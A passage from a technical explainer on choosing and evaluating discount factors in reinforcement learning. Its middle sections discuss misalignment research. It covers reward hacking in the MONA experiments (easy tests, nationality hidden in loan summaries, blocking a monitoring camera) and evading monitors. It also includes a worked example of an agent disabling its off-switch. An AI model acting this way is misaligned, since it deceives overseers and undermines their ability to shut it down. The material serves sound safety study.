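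$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\eta_t)\,Q(s,a) + \eta_t\Bigl[(1-\gamma_t)\,r + \gamma_t \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\Bigr].$$

The factor $1-\gamma_t$ in front of the reward keeps all values between 0 and 1 if the rewards are in that range. As γ approaches 1, every value approaches the best average reward, so a change in γ no longer causes a jump. But the factor also shrinks the differences the agent needs to choose actions. In the loop, the difference between A and B falls from 0.21 at γ = 0.9 to 0.02 at γ = 0.99, whereas centering keeps it at about 2.

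The analysis assumes a table of values, a weakly communicating MDP and a simulator that can produce a next state for every pair of state and action in every round. The agent does not need to know the span of the optimal bias. Jiao and colleagues prove how many samples are enough, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors:

| Goal | Samples per state-action pair | With a span of 10 and ε = 0.1 |
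|---|---|---|
| Estimate the best average reward to within ε | $(\text{span}/\varepsilon)^3$ | 1 million |
| Find a policy that loses at most ε per step | $(\text{span}/\varepsilon)^5$ | 10 billion |

The shrinking differences may explain why finding a good policy takes so many more samples than estimating the reward rate. The first result improves on a 2024 analysis by Jin and colleagues, which had a fifth power and required a stronger assumption about how quickly the effect of the starting state fades under every policy. If several agents share what they learn, the number of samples each one needs is inversely proportional to the number of agents.

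Changing γ is simple, but a more efficient method is known. Jiao and colleagues cite a 2025 algorithm by Lee and colleagues that finds a good policy with $(\text{span}/\varepsilon)^2$ samples per pair, or 10,000 in the example. It uses a more complicated sampling scheme to reduce noise. Every algorithm needs at least about $\text{span}/\varepsilon^2$ samples on some problems, which is 1,000 here.

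### Comparing the methods

| Method | What the agent optimises | What the engineer must tune | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward centering | Discounted value at the chosen γ | γ and the step size for $\bar R$ | Stays myopic if γ is too low; can change episodic tasks |
| Average-reward learning | Average reward | The step size for $\bar R$ | States with different attainable reward rates; hard tasks without resets |
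| Taylor expansion | An approximation to the value at a higher γ′ | γ, γ′, the order and the share of the correction | Consequences far beyond the original horizon |
| Reward tweaking | Discounted sum of learned rewards | γ, the reward network and the length of the stretches | Tasks without an end; very small γ; high computing cost |
| Scheduled γ | Discounted value as γ changes | The schedules for γ and the learning rate | Proven only for tables and a full simulator |

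For a continuing task with connected states, reward centering is the easiest of these methods to try. It adds one number and one line of code to an existing algorithm, and setting γ = 1 turns the result into an average-reward method. The engineer can then compare several horizons by changing only γ.

### Whether the discounted baselines had a fair chance

A new method can look good because the discounted method it is compared with used a poor γ. Naik and colleagues largely avoid this problem in their queue experiment. They ran Q-learning with and without centering, using values of γ between 0.5 and 1, and chose the best learning rate for each γ. Centering matched or beat ordinary Q-learning at every γ, including the one where ordinary Q-learning did best.

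Tessler and Mannor ran their baseline with eight values of γ, the widest search on a robot task. Testing only γ = 0.97 would have shown the score more than tripling, but the scores at the best settings differ by only 7 per cent, so the search considerably reduces their apparent success. But they kept TD3's other settings at their original values and tested only one robot.

The MuJoCo comparison by Wan and colleagues is less even. The uncentered algorithms ran with γ = 0.99 and 0.999, while the centered ones ran with those two values and γ = 1, each combined with five step sizes for $\bar R$. The reported improvements therefore compare the best of two settings with the best of fifteen, which will usually look better even if centering has no effect. This could explain improvements of a few per cent, but is unlikely to explain a doubling on Humanoid. The choice of 0.99 was reasonable, given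 the earlier results of Amit and colleagues with TD3.

Tang and colleagues also compared their method only with ordinary PPO at γ = 0.99 and 0.999, using five runs each. They tuned PPO's learning rate, which favours the baseline, but they also tuned the share of the correction for their own method. A method that lengthens the horizon slightly should have to beat PPO with a slightly higher γ, such as 0.995, because raising γ might have worked just as well.

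## When short-sighted training produces misaligned behaviour

An AI system is misaligned when it behaves in ways its designer did not intend. A short training horizon can cause misalignment even when every reward is correct.

Suppose an agent runs a machine and decides every ten steps whether to service it. Skipping a service adds 1 to the reward immediately but causes damage that subtracts 5 after 200 steps. Later services cannot undo this damage. The owner judges the agent by its undiscounted return, which each skipped service lowers by 4.

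| γ | How much the later cost of 5 counts | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.67 | skips the service |
| 0.995 | 1.83 | services the machine |
| 0.999 | 4.09 | services the machine |

Servicing and skipping are equally good when $5\gamma^{200} = 1$, which gives γ ≈ 0.992. Below that value, the agent skips every service. Over 1,000 steps, it saves 100 in service costs but incurs 400 in damage, and the last 20 skipped services cause another 100 in damage after the run ends. A test run of 200 steps would record the savings but none of the damage.

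### Other causes of the same neglect

If the designer had left the damage out of the reward function, skipping would be the best policy at every γ, so the designer would have to correct the reward rather than lengthen the horizon.

Failed optimisation can produce the same behaviour. With the right reward and γ = 0.995, servicing the machine is the best policy for the training objective, but the agent may never learn that the damage comes from a decision it made 200 steps earlier. More data or a better algorithm can solve this problem, but at γ = 0.99 a better algorithm only makes the agent skip services more reliably, because skipping them maximises the training objective.

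Short horizons do the most harm when the agent cannot reverse a decision. A short-sighted driving agent can still brake when a crash is seconds away. But if an irreversible decision will damage a machine much later, the agent can no longer prevent the damage by the time it counts for much in the discounted return.

### Knox's account of misalignment by discounting

In his lecture *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, Brad Knox lists discounting among the ways a reinforcement-learning problem can become misaligned. He calls a reward function perfectly aligned if it ranks outcomes, and gambles between them, in the same order as the person the agent serves. In his driving example, reaching the destination has a return of 10, staying parked 0 and crashing −50. A car that arrives nine times out of ten and otherwise crashes has an expected return of 4, so this reward function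 ranks it above a parked car. If the passenger would rather stay parked, the reward function is misaligned.

Discounting can upset the ranking even when the rewards are right. It favoured the safer policy in the pole-balancing example, but it can favour a gamble when an agent receives −1 on every step until it reaches a goal. The undiscounted return is then minus the travel time, so the best policy has the shortest average time. Suppose the agent can choose between two routes:

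| Route | Average time | Discounted return at γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Always 200 steps | 200 | −86.6 |
| 20 or 400 steps, with equal chances | 210 | −58.2 |

At γ = 0.99 the agent gambles on the second route, which is slower on average, because it gives little weight to the difference between 200 and 400 steps.

Knox mainly objects to discounting in the evaluation criterion, and recommends removing discounting from every episodic task. For continuing tasks, he calls exponential discounting a "seemingly necessary evil" because it keeps returns finite, although average reward also avoids infinite totals. He treats the training discount factor as a separate choice. In the deep-learning papers he had seen, it was never above 0.999 and usually no higher than 0.99.

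He gives two reasons for leaving episodic tasks undiscounted. An undiscounted return is easier to read, since it may be a travel time or a probability of winning. He also says people do not evaluate outcomes with exponential discounting, though he cites no evidence for this in his slides. Pitis makes the weaker point that nobody has shown that fixed discounting is a suitable model of human preferences.

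To check whether γ suits a task, Knox suggests converting it into time. For a self-driving car that acts every 0.1 seconds, the results are:

| γ | Delay at which a reward keeps 10 per cent of its weight | Delay at which it keeps 1 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2.2 seconds | 4.4 seconds |
| 0.99 | 23 seconds | 46 seconds |
| 0.999 | 3.8 minutes | 7.7 minutes |

This check finds consequences that the agent practically ignores, but it can miss consequences that are discounted less heavily. At γ = 0.99, a reward keeps 10 per cent of its weight after 229 steps. The damage to the machine occurs after 200 steps and keeps 13 per cent of its weight, yet the agent still skips the service. The designer therefore also has to compare the discounted cost of the damage with the immediate gain from skipping the service.

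Knox defines outer alignment as a match between the problem people give an AI optimiser and what they want, however well the optimiser solves it. By this definition, training with a correct reward function but too low a γ is a failure of outer alignment, because γ is part of the problem the algorithm solves.

Raising γ is not always safe, however, because designers may have adjusted the reward to suit the old value. In a survey that Knox describes, 92 per cent of 24 expert practitioners had designed their latest reward function by trial and error. His group found in experiments that the best reward function for one combination of algorithm, settings and task was often not the best for another. A reward that produces good behaviour at γ = 0.99 may therefore not do so at 0.999.

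### When people give the rewards

Knox had earlier studied a case in which short-sighted agents followed their trainers' intentions better than far-sighted ones. In *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, Knox and Stone (2014) asked people recruited online to teach a simulated robot to find water in a 30-cell grid. The trainers pressed one key for reward (1) and another for punishment (−1). The agent learned to predict these signals and used the predictions as its rewards. It updated its plan about 40 times per step, so its behaviour was close to optimal for the rewards it had learned.

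In the episodic version, reaching the water ended the attempt. Knox and Stone randomly assigned trainers to agents with γ = 0, 0.7, 0.9, 0.99 or 1. The more far-sighted the agent, the less often it reached the water. After they removed unusable sessions, each group had only 7 to 10 trainers, but the difference between γ = 0 and γ = 1 was statistically significant (p = 0.0006).

The cause was that people tended to give more reward than punishment, as two-thirds of these trainers did. An agent can then earn more by walking in circles than by reaching the goal, where the rewards stop. Suppose that circling earns 0.5 per step, while the direct route earns 1 per step for ten steps:

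| γ | Value of circling forever | Value of going to the goal |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 5 | 6.5 |
| 0.99 | 50 | 9.6 |

Knox and Stone call such loops positive circuits and found at least one in 35 of the 42 reward models the agents had learned. They also tested reward models from 19 people who had taught an agent to drive a car up a hill. With γ = 1, all 19 models led to the worst possible performance, and with γ = 0.99, 18 did. Those people had trained an agent with γ = 0, though, so they may have got used to rewarding each action separately.

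The problem largely disappeared when the researchers turned the grid into a continuing task by sending the robot back to the start whenever it found the water. Reaching the water no longer cut off its rewards. With 107 trainers, success rates were similar for every γ below 1.

Far-sighted agents in this version also learned more about the goal. Knox and Stone blocked the best route for the agents that had learned to find the water reliably. Nine of the 19 agents with γ = 0.99 found another way within 100 steps, compared with one of 14 at γ = 0.9 and none at lower values. An agent with γ = 0 learns only which actions the trainer likes, so its knowledge is of little use when those actions stop working.

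A continuing task was not enough when the agent planned less thoroughly. Knox and Stone tried an algorithm that, like many practical algorithms, mostly updated the values of states near the agent. At γ = 0.99, the median time to first reach the water rose from 70 to 250 steps. Positive rewards probably raised the values of nearby states, while distant states kept their initial value of 0. Knox and Stone therefore recommended short horizons for applications at the time, and research on longer horizons in continuing tasks.

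In one experiment, on an episodic version of the task with a failure state, the weaker planner brought the robot to the water more reliably than the nearly optimal planner did, probably because it was worse at finding positive circuits. Poor optimisation can hide an error in the objective that a better algorithm may expose.

These experiments are consistent with the maintenance example. The owner's reward function contains the true costs, so a short horizon ignores part of them. The trainers' signals, added up over time, did not measure how quickly the robot found water, so a short horizon limits the effect of these misleading rewards.

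### When the reward already includes the future

A far-sighted agent can also become misaligned when its rewards reflect what people expect to happen later. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) show in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* that even a slight error of this kind can produce the worst possible average reward.

In a numerical version of the example, an agent waits about 100 steps for a chance to enter a preparation state, where the correct reward is −1 per step. It can then stay there or move on to the goal, which gives a reward of 100 and sends it back to waiting. A person values preparation because it leads to the goal, and the reward function mistakenly gives preparation a reward of 5 per step instead of −1.

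| Policy | True average reward | Average under the mistaken reward |
|---|---|---|
| Move on to the goal | 0.97 | 1.03 |
| Stay in preparation | −1 | 5 |

An agent that maximises the mistaken average reward prepares forever and never reaches the goal. The mistaken reward of 5 is small compared with the reward of 100, but the agent can collect the 5 on every step and the 100 only about once every 102 steps.

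More generally, Marklund and colleagues consider a reward function that mixes the true reward $r$ with the value function $V_*$, which here is the bias of the optimal policy:

$$\hat r = (1-\beta)\,r + \beta V_*.$$

For any fixed share β above 0, maximising $\hat r$ provably leads to the worst true average reward if the goal's reward is large enough and the wait is long enough. The proof covers only this three-state example.

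Common methods of reward learning can cause such a mixture. People compare short stretches of behaviour, and the algorithm assumes that they judge only the rewards within each stretch. If they also consider where each stretch leads, the learned reward absorbs some of the later value. Marklund and colleagues prove that when people compare single steps in this way, the learned reward can equal the value function plus a constant, even with unlimited data. They also cite a 2018 experiment by Ibarz and others with learned rewards in the video game Montezuma's Revenge. The agent had to use a ladder to reach a key, but it stayed at the top rung.

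They analysed average reward and did not test discounted agents. For the numerical version, we calculate that an agent with the mistaken reward stays in preparation if γ is above about 0.96 and moves on to the goal at γ = 0.9. The lower factor gives a better result under the true reward because the agent no longer counts the false reward over hundreds of future steps.

If the learned reward is the value function, the agent needs to look only one step ahead. Moving to the state with the highest expected value is optimal in this setting, because that value already includes later rewards. Adding up values over many steps counts the same future rewards more than once.

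### Short horizons with far-sighted approval

Some alignment researchers deliberately have a person judge the long-term effects while the agent optimises only the next step. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) developed one such method, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA), at Google DeepMind.

The method targets reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward in a way that its designer would reject. Designers usually deal with this by changing the reward after they notice bad behaviour, but an agent may find a plan over several steps that nobody understands well enough to reject. MONA takes away the incentive for such plans. The agent chooses the action with the highest sum of two immediate rewards:

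$$\pi(s) = \arg\max_a \bigl[\,r^I(s,a) + r^A(s,a)\,\bigr].$$

Here $r^I$ is the ordinary reward for the step, and $r^A$ is the overseer's approval, an estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. The training discount factor is therefore 0. The overseer must give this approval without seeing the action's outcome, since otherwise the agent could learn to influence the outcome to gain approval.

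With this method, an agent that runs the machine can learn to service it even if its horizon is one step. Skipping a service saves 1, and an engineer who expects damage of 5 adds an approval of −5, for a total of −4. The estimate doesn't have to be accurate, because any expected damage above 1 makes servicing the better choice. But if the engineer doesn't know that skipped services cause damage, the agent will skip them.

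Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three tasks, giving both methods the same rewards:

| Task | The unwanted strategy |
|---|---|
| Write tests for a program, then write the program | Write easy tests that a bad program can pass |
| Rewrite a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decide | Hide hints about nationality in the text |
| Push one box into a hole while a camera watches | Block the camera and push in two boxes |

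Language models carried out the first two tasks, each in two steps. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the reward for the second step also counts towards the first, so an agent that writes easy tests benefits when its program passes them. Under MONA, the tests earn a reward only for being valid and correct.

In the programming task, ordinary reinforcement learning achieved a higher measured reward, but MONA's programs did better on a separate set of high-quality tests. These results are averages over ten training runs per method. The setting was artificial because the researchers had instructed the model to act as a bad programmer to leave room for improvement.

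In the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues generated the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70 per cent of the time. The ordinary agent learned to describe the same finances more favourably for some nationalities, without naming them, and then used the tone of the text to decide. When the researchers changed only the nationality in the applications, the ordinary agent's performance dropped sharply. MONA's performance did not change, and was close to the best possible without using nationality. The ordinary agent earned more reward than MONA by breaking the rule against using nationality.

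MONA is harder to accept when it keeps an agent from learning a good strategy. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo, a Go program that made a famous move in 2016 that experts first took for a mistake. An overseer who does not see the point of such a move will not approve it, so an agent trained with MONA would probably not learn it. In games the reward is exactly right, so a surprising strategy that wins is a better one, but where the reward is only a rough measure, a surprising strategy with a high score may be either a discovery or a reward hack.

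MONA also fails if the overseer bases approval on actual results. In another loan experiment, the researchers let a fixed copy of the model make the decision and used the result as approval for the rewritten text. The agent again learned to convey nationality through the tone of its summary. MONA cannot prevent single-step reward hacks either, such as writing a program that contains the expected answers to its tests.

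Farquhar and colleagues wrote in January 2025 that current systems probably did not need MONA and that developers should first improve their monitoring. They recommend MONA when hidden failures would be unacceptable and developers do not trust the monitor to catch them all. Training against an imperfect monitor can teach an agent to evade it.

### Far-sighted agents and control over the future

A related worry is that far-sighted agents will seek power, because control over their surroundings helps with almost any long-term goal. Farquhar and colleagues prove a limited result about this. They define an agent as having an incentive to control something if direct control over it could raise the agent's score. An ordinary reinforcement-learning agent has such an incentive for every later state and reward in the episode, while a MONA agent has none beyond the current step. A MONA agent can still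 gain by misleading the overseer about its present action.

The theorem describes incentives, and a trained agent may never find a way to act on them. Removing the incentive also does not guarantee good behaviour. Farquhar and colleagues note that a model may pursue a reward hack because of a character it acquired elsewhere in training.

Any γ above 0 leaves an agent some incentive to control the future, and the strength of that incentive depends on γ. Suppose an agent receives a reward of 1 per step and its owner will switch it off after 100 steps. The agent can disable the switch now by giving up 5 units of reward, which preserves later rewards worth $\gamma^{100}/(1-\gamma)$. At γ = 0.9, these rewards are worth only 0.0003. At γ = 0.99, they are worth 37, so the agent disables the switch. The break-even point is about γ = 0.978.

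The same agent services the machine only if γ is above 0.992, so any γ high enough for good maintenance is also high enough to make disabling the switch worthwhile. Changing γ can't make the agent consider only the long-term effects its owner wants it to consider and leave the others alone.

The owner could add a penalty for disabling the switch, but the minimum effective penalty grows with the horizon, from about 116 at γ = 0.995 to about 900 at γ = 0.999. The owner also has to anticipate that the agent might disable the switch. With MONA, an engineer can approve maintenance without foreseeing every form of tampering, because the agent gains nothing from later rewards.

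A wrong reward can give an agent a different reason to stay on. Marklund and colleagues imagine a person who wants an agent to shut down and who also rewards steps towards shutdown. An agent that treats these steps as valuable in themselves may repeat them indefinitely and never shut down, since shutting down would end the rewards.

### What counts as a step for a language model

A language model's horizon depends on the length of a step as well as on the discount factor. Farquhar and colleagues end a step when the agent receives a reward or a response from its environment that it can react to. In their language-model tasks, a complete set of tests or a complete program is one step, so a one-step horizon covers everything the model writes in one response. If the discount applied to every word instead, with γ = 0.99, a reward at the end of a 500-word response would count for less than 1 per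 cent of its full value when the model chose the first word.

Both of these tasks end after the second response, so even with γ = 1 the agent could not optimise for any reward after the second. The important choice is whether the second reward counts towards the first response. In longer tasks, a model has more opportunities to prepare a later reward hack.

If one step includes hundreds of actions on a computer, an agent could carry out an entire harmful plan within that step, and MONA would not remove the incentive to do so. Farquhar and colleagues advise making steps small enough for an overseer to evaluate accurately.

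### Matching the horizon to the reward

The argument for a long horizon applies when the reward records real results as they happen, as the machine's repair bills do, and the designer is confident that no harmful strategy would score well. In that case, shortening the horizon removes real costs from the agent's objective. Knox and Stone's results also support a long horizon in continuing tasks with human trainers, provided the agent can plan well enough to use it.

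The argument for a short horizon applies when the reward already contains a judgement about later effects, or when a long plan could exploit mistakes in the reward. If delayed consequences matter, someone using a short horizon has to include them in the immediate reward, and the agent then accounts for them only as well as that person predicted them.

Farquhar and colleagues also describe a compromise in which the agent adds up ordinary rewards over a fixed number of steps and receives an overseer's approval for the state it reaches afterwards. Unlike discounting, this gives later rewards no weight. At γ = 0.9, a reward hack worth 1,000 that takes 50 steps still counts as 5, which may be enough for the agent to pursue it. A cutoff after 20 steps removes that reward from the calculation, although later rewards can still affect the agent indirectly by shaping how it will act within those 20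 steps.

Experiments in the camera task varied how many steps ahead the agent looked and how much random error was added to the calculated approvals. With accurate approvals, an agent that looked one step ahead pushed in a single box, as intended, while agents with long horizons blocked the camera. With less accurate approvals, the agent had to look further ahead to complete the task at all. Even when the errors were large, some intermediate horizons led to good performance without blocking the camera.

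## How to choose, measure and report the evaluation criterion

An engineer can tell whether a short training horizon helps or harms only by judging every agent with the same score. That score has to come from what the owner wants, and the owner should fix it before anyone picks γ. Four questions usually settle it:

1. Do the people who judge the agent prefer early rewards, or could an outside event end the task at any time? If so, use the discounted value from realistic start states, with a $\gamma_{\text{eval}}$ that matches the preference or the risk.
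2. If not, do they know how long the agent will run? If so, use the undiscounted return over that many steps.
3. If the agent will run indefinitely, use the average reward.
4. Could early losses or permanent damage matter more than the chosen score reflects? If so, report them as a second number.

For the first question, suppose the owner discounts money at a yearly rate $i$, the task has a yearly chance $q$ of ending, and a step lasts Δ years. Then

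$$\gamma_{\text{eval}} = \left(\frac{1-q}{1+i}\right)^{\Delta}.$$

A warehouse owner with a 5 per cent discount rate and a 2 per cent yearly risk of closure gets a daily factor of 0.99981, or a horizon of about 14.5 years. If she knows she will replace the agent after ten years, the discounted sum stops at that point. The closure risk $q$ belongs in the formula only if the agent cannot influence it.

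The fourth question matters most with average reward, because temporary changes in reward don't affect the long-run average. The owner could ask for the highest average reward among policies that lose at most $10,000 in the first year. With this limit, she doesn't have to decide how much long-run profit would make up for a dollar lost at the start.

A limit on failures works in the same way, but rare failures take a lot of data to rule out. If failures occur independently at a constant rate, and an agent runs for $N$ steps without one, the 95 per cent upper limit on that rate is about $3/N$ per step. Showing that an agent fails less than once in a million steps therefore takes about three million steps without a failure.

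### Tuning the training discount factor

Once the criterion is fixed, γ is a training setting to tune, like the learning rate. The engineer trains agents at several values of γ and scores every resulting policy with that criterion. It makes sense to space the values by horizon, for example 30, 100, 300 and 1,000 steps, and to include a horizon well beyond the longest delay expected to matter. Each γ needs its own search over learning rates, because a rate that suits γ = 0.99 may not suit 0.999. If the highest γ scores best, the engineer should try a higher one. The best of several noisy scores usually overestimates performance, so the final score should come from new training runs with the chosen settings.

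Such a search has to balance policy quality against learning speed. On a small navigation task with a Blackwell discount factor of about 0.83, Dewanto and Gallagher found that Q-learning settled on inferior policies when γ was lower and learned more slowly when γ was higher, so a value near 0.83 worked best.

Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Algorithm Configuration*, provide a larger example of tuning against a fixed criterion. Their agent adjusts a genetic algorithm while it searches for a hidden string of bits. The task is episodic, and the criterion is the expected running time of the search. They trained a variant of DQN with five values of γ, using both the original rewards and rewards from which they had subtracted a constant. For strings of 300 bits, the best policies had these running times, divided by the length of the string (lower is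 better):

| γ | Original rewards | Shifted rewards |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 8.21 | 7.26 |
| 0.99 | 8.62 | 5.99 |
| 0.995 | 7.20 | 6.19 |
| 0.9998 | 6.13 | 6.37 |
| 1 | 6.03 | 6.28 |

Training without discounting gave the best result with the original rewards, but γ = 0.99 was best with the shifted rewards. Someone who had tuned γ before shifting the rewards would have kept the wrong value. The running times can be compared across the whole table because they are measured without using γ or the shift.

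### Why each agent's own discounted return is no use

Training software often reports each agent's discounted return at the γ it trained with, so these returns are not comparable between agents trained with different γ. For example, an agent that earns 1 per step has a return of 100 at γ = 0.99, while a better agent that earns 2 per step has a return of only 20 at γ = 0.9.

Multiplying each return by $1-\gamma$ corrects the scale and gives the right answers in this example, 1 and 2, but the weights on rewards at different times still depend on γ. Suppose a policy earns 3 on each of its first ten steps and 1 per step afterwards. Its rescaled return is 2.30 at γ = 0.9 and 1.19 at γ = 0.99, although its behaviour is the same. A difference between two agents' rescaled returns may therefore be due only to their discount factors.

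### A two-by-two test for myopia

If agents with a low γ and a high γ earn different average rewards, the engineer will want to know why. One way to find out is to score both policies on two measures: the discounted value at the low γ, and the average reward. The two-choice problem with five-step loops, where the left loop pays 1 at once and the right loop pays 2 at the end, gives the following results:

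| Policy | Discounted value at γ = 0.8 | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Trained at γ = 0.8, always goes left | 1.49 | 0.2 |
| Trained at γ = 0.99, always goes right | 1.22 | 0.4 |

The low-γ agent is better at what it trained for and worse at what its owner wants. This is the pattern that indicates myopia.

Now suppose that training at γ = 0.9 succeeds, while an agent trained at γ = 0.999 has learned nothing and still picks a loop at random:

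| Policy | Discounted value at γ = 0.9 | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Trained at γ = 0.9, always goes right | 3.20 | 0.4 |
| Trained at γ = 0.999, picks at random | 2.82 | 0.3 |

Here the low-γ policy wins on both measures, which suggests that training with the high γ failed. All four patterns have a likely explanation:

| Low-γ policy's discounted value | Low-γ policy's average reward | Likely explanation |
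|---|---|---|
| higher | lower | the low-γ agent is myopic |
| higher | higher | high-γ training failed |
| lower | lower | low-γ training failed even at its own objective |
| lower | higher | both failed, or the differences are noise |

The discounted values of both policies must be computed from the same starting states. *Comparing Discounted and Average-Cost Markov Decision Processes* (Solms, 2021) considers two ways to combine a policy's discounted values into one number: weighting all states equally, or weighting them by how often the policy visits them. Weighting by visits would make the test uninformative, because it gives the average reward divided by $1-\gamma$, so both columns would always rank the policies the same way.

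Each discounted run can be fairly short. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, 688 steps are enough to estimate a value with a cutoff error of at most 0.1, according to a formula that Dewanto and Gallagher cite.

The test is inconclusive in some cases. When the low-γ policy wins on both measures, the high γ may still be too low, so that the agent accounts for a later gain but not the loss that follows it. Scoring both policies at the high γ as well helps distinguish this from a training failure. If the low-γ policy wins there too, high-γ training failed at its own objective. If it loses, high-γ training worked, but the agent's horizon is still too short.

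Even the pattern for myopia does not prove that the short horizon is the cause, since a low-γ agent might improve on both measures with better training. The engineer can check by training the agent for longer. If its discounted value rises while its average reward falls or stays low, the short horizon is the more likely cause.

Equal average rewards are the hardest result to interpret, because the task may not need a long horizon or both agents may have missed the same delayed consequence. Testing a hand-written policy that accounts for the suspected consequence can help distinguish these cases. If that policy earns a higher average reward than both agents, they missed something.

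### Measuring a policy that never stops

The engineer first has to decide whether the agent keeps learning during the measurement. Switching off learning and exploration shows how much reward the current policy would earn if deployed unchanged. If the agent will keep learning after deployment, the engineer should instead measure the reward it earns while learning, including what it loses by exploring. The two results can differ considerably, so the engineer should report which one was measured.

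The first and last states of a run can shift the average by up to the span of the bias divided by the length of the run. For a warehouse with a span of $2,000, the shift is at most $2 a day over 1,000 days. Leaving out a warm-up period reduces this error, but if the criterion includes start-up losses, the engineer has to report them separately.

Running the policy from several very different states, such as empty and full shelves, shows whether the warm-up was long enough. If the average rewards still differ after a long run by more than chance would explain, the policy's reward rate may depend on where it starts, which a single average over all the runs would hide.

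Random variation is harder to judge because consecutive rewards are usually correlated. A warehouse that is out of stock today will probably be short tomorrow as well, so a second bad day adds little information. If single rewards have a standard deviation σ, and $\rho_k$ is the correlation between rewards $k$ steps apart, the standard error of the average over a long run of $n$ steps is approximately

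$$\text{SE} = \sigma\sqrt{\frac{\kappa}{n}}, \qquad \kappa = 1 + 2\sum_{k=1}^{\infty}\rho_k.$$

The factor κ is how much correlation between rewards inflates the variance of their average. It equals 1 for independent rewards. If rewards $k$ steps apart have correlation $\rho^k$, κ is $(1+\rho)/(1-\rho)$, which is 99 at ρ = 0.98.

With σ = 1 and κ = 100, the standard error is $10/\sqrt{n}$, so reducing it to 0.01 takes a million steps. Someone who treated the rewards as independent would stop after 10,000 steps, where the true standard error is 0.1, ten times as large as they think.

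The engineer can estimate the standard error without knowing the correlations by cutting the million steps into 20 blocks of 50,000, averaging each block, and dividing the standard deviation of the 20 averages by $\sqrt{20}$. The blocks have to be much longer than the time over which rewards stay correlated. In this example the block averages would have a standard deviation of about 0.045, which gives a standard error of 0.01 again.

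The difference between two policies' averages is noisier than either average. If the averages are independent and each has a standard error of 0.01, their difference has a standard error of about 0.014. In a simulator, the engineer can reduce this error by giving both policies the same sequence of customer demand. If the averages then have a correlation of 0.9, the standard error of the difference falls to about 0.0045.

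Everything above concerns measuring a single policy. Comparing two values of γ also requires several training runs for each, because the same algorithm can learn very different policies in different runs. When Wan and colleagues deployed the policies that DDPG had learned on HalfCheetah, the mean over ten runs was 11.1 with a standard error of 1.9. If most of that variation comes from training, measuring each policy for longer would barely reduce the standard error. Halving it would take about 40 training runs.

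A real difference may also be too small to detect in a simulation. Solms compared policies for admitting customers to a queue and found that the theoretically optimal policy was not always significantly better than the alternatives. In such cases, an alternative that takes less computation may be the sensible choice.

### Treating a time limit as a true ending

Engineers often cut a continuing task into short runs during training, so that the agent starts from many different states. Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017), in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, call it a "common mistake" to let the algorithm treat such a cutoff as a real ending. The correct target for the value of the current state is

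$$y = \begin{cases} r & \text{if the task really ends} \\ r + \gamma V(s') & \text{otherwise, including at a time limit.} \end{cases}$$

The mistake shortens the agent's effective horizon. If the agent does not observe the elapsed time, the time limit looks like a random ending. With runs of 1,000 steps, the chance of ending is about 1 in 1,000 per step, so the agent behaves roughly as if its discount factor were 0.999γ. Its effective horizon is then 91 steps instead of 100 at γ = 0.99, but 500 steps instead of 1,000 at γ = 0.999. A comparison of the two values would therefore understate how much a long horizon can help.

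Handling time limits correctly made a large difference in one experiment by Pardo and colleagues. They trained a one-legged Hopper robot in runs of only 200 steps, and it learned to hop for at least a million steps, or about two hours. The correction also increased total reward by about 10 to 20 per cent on two walking tasks in *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021). *Learning to Locomote* (2020) reports clear gains on Ant and HalfCheetah, where runs often reach the limit, and notes that papers frequently omit how they handle time limits.

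If the time limit is part of the task, the agent should know how much time it has left. Pardo and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that can wait for no reward or jump once for a reward of 1, after which it loses 1 on every further step. The best plan is to jump at the last moment, and only an agent that observes the remaining time can learn it. Similarly, a Hopper that knew the remaining time learned to throw itself forward just before the end, which gained distance but would have ended in a fall. This behaviour is good under a fixed-length criterion but bad in a continuing task. A test that runs well past the training limit would reveal it.

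### Keeping γ fixed when the time step changes

A discount factor applies per step, so its meaning depends on how long a step lasts. At ten decisions per second, γ = 0.99 gives a horizon of 10 seconds. If an engineer speeds the controller up to 100 decisions per second and leaves γ alone, the horizon shrinks to one second. To keep it the same, the new factor has to be

$$\gamma_{\text{new}} = \gamma_{\text{old}}^{\,\Delta_{\text{new}}/\Delta_{\text{old}}} = 0.99^{0.01/0.1} \approx 0.9990,$$

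where Δ is the length of a step. *Time Discretization-Invariant Safe Action Repetition for Policy Gradient Methods* (2021) uses the same rule, $\gamma_\delta = \gamma^\delta$, with the step length δ as the exponent. *Making Deep Q-learning methods robust to time discretization* (2019) applies it even to the baseline algorithms, "to prevent unfair shortsightedness".

Rewards also need to be adjusted for step length. If the robot receives a reward of 1 per step at both speeds, the faster controller appears to collect ten times as much reward per second. The 2019 paper therefore multiplies a reward rate by the length of the step. *An Idiosyncrasy of Time-discretization in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) also multiplies each discounted return by its own per-step γ when comparing returns across step lengths. In the example, this lowers the return by 1 per cent at the slower speed and by 0.1 per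 cent at the faster one. It doesn't change any rankings when the step length is fixed.

Some agents make decisions at irregular intervals. An elevator controller, for instance, may wait five seconds or a minute for the next call. *Novel RL approach for efficient Elevator Group Control Systems* (2025) describes discounting either per unit of time or per decision. Discounting per decision is simpler, but the agent's horizon in seconds then depends on how busy the building is.

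The evaluation criterion must also count reward either per unit of time or per decision. An action that earns 3 in one second is better than one that earns 5 in two seconds by the first measure, but worse by the second. For most owners, reward per unit of time is the relevant measure.

### A published protocol

Wan and colleagues' comparison of γ = 0.99 and 0.999 is a good example to follow. They scored every agent by average reward, whatever its γ, and repeated each setting ten times. They used random actions as the baseline. Their tables mark which differences are statistically significant under Welch's t-test, which allows the two groups to have different variances.

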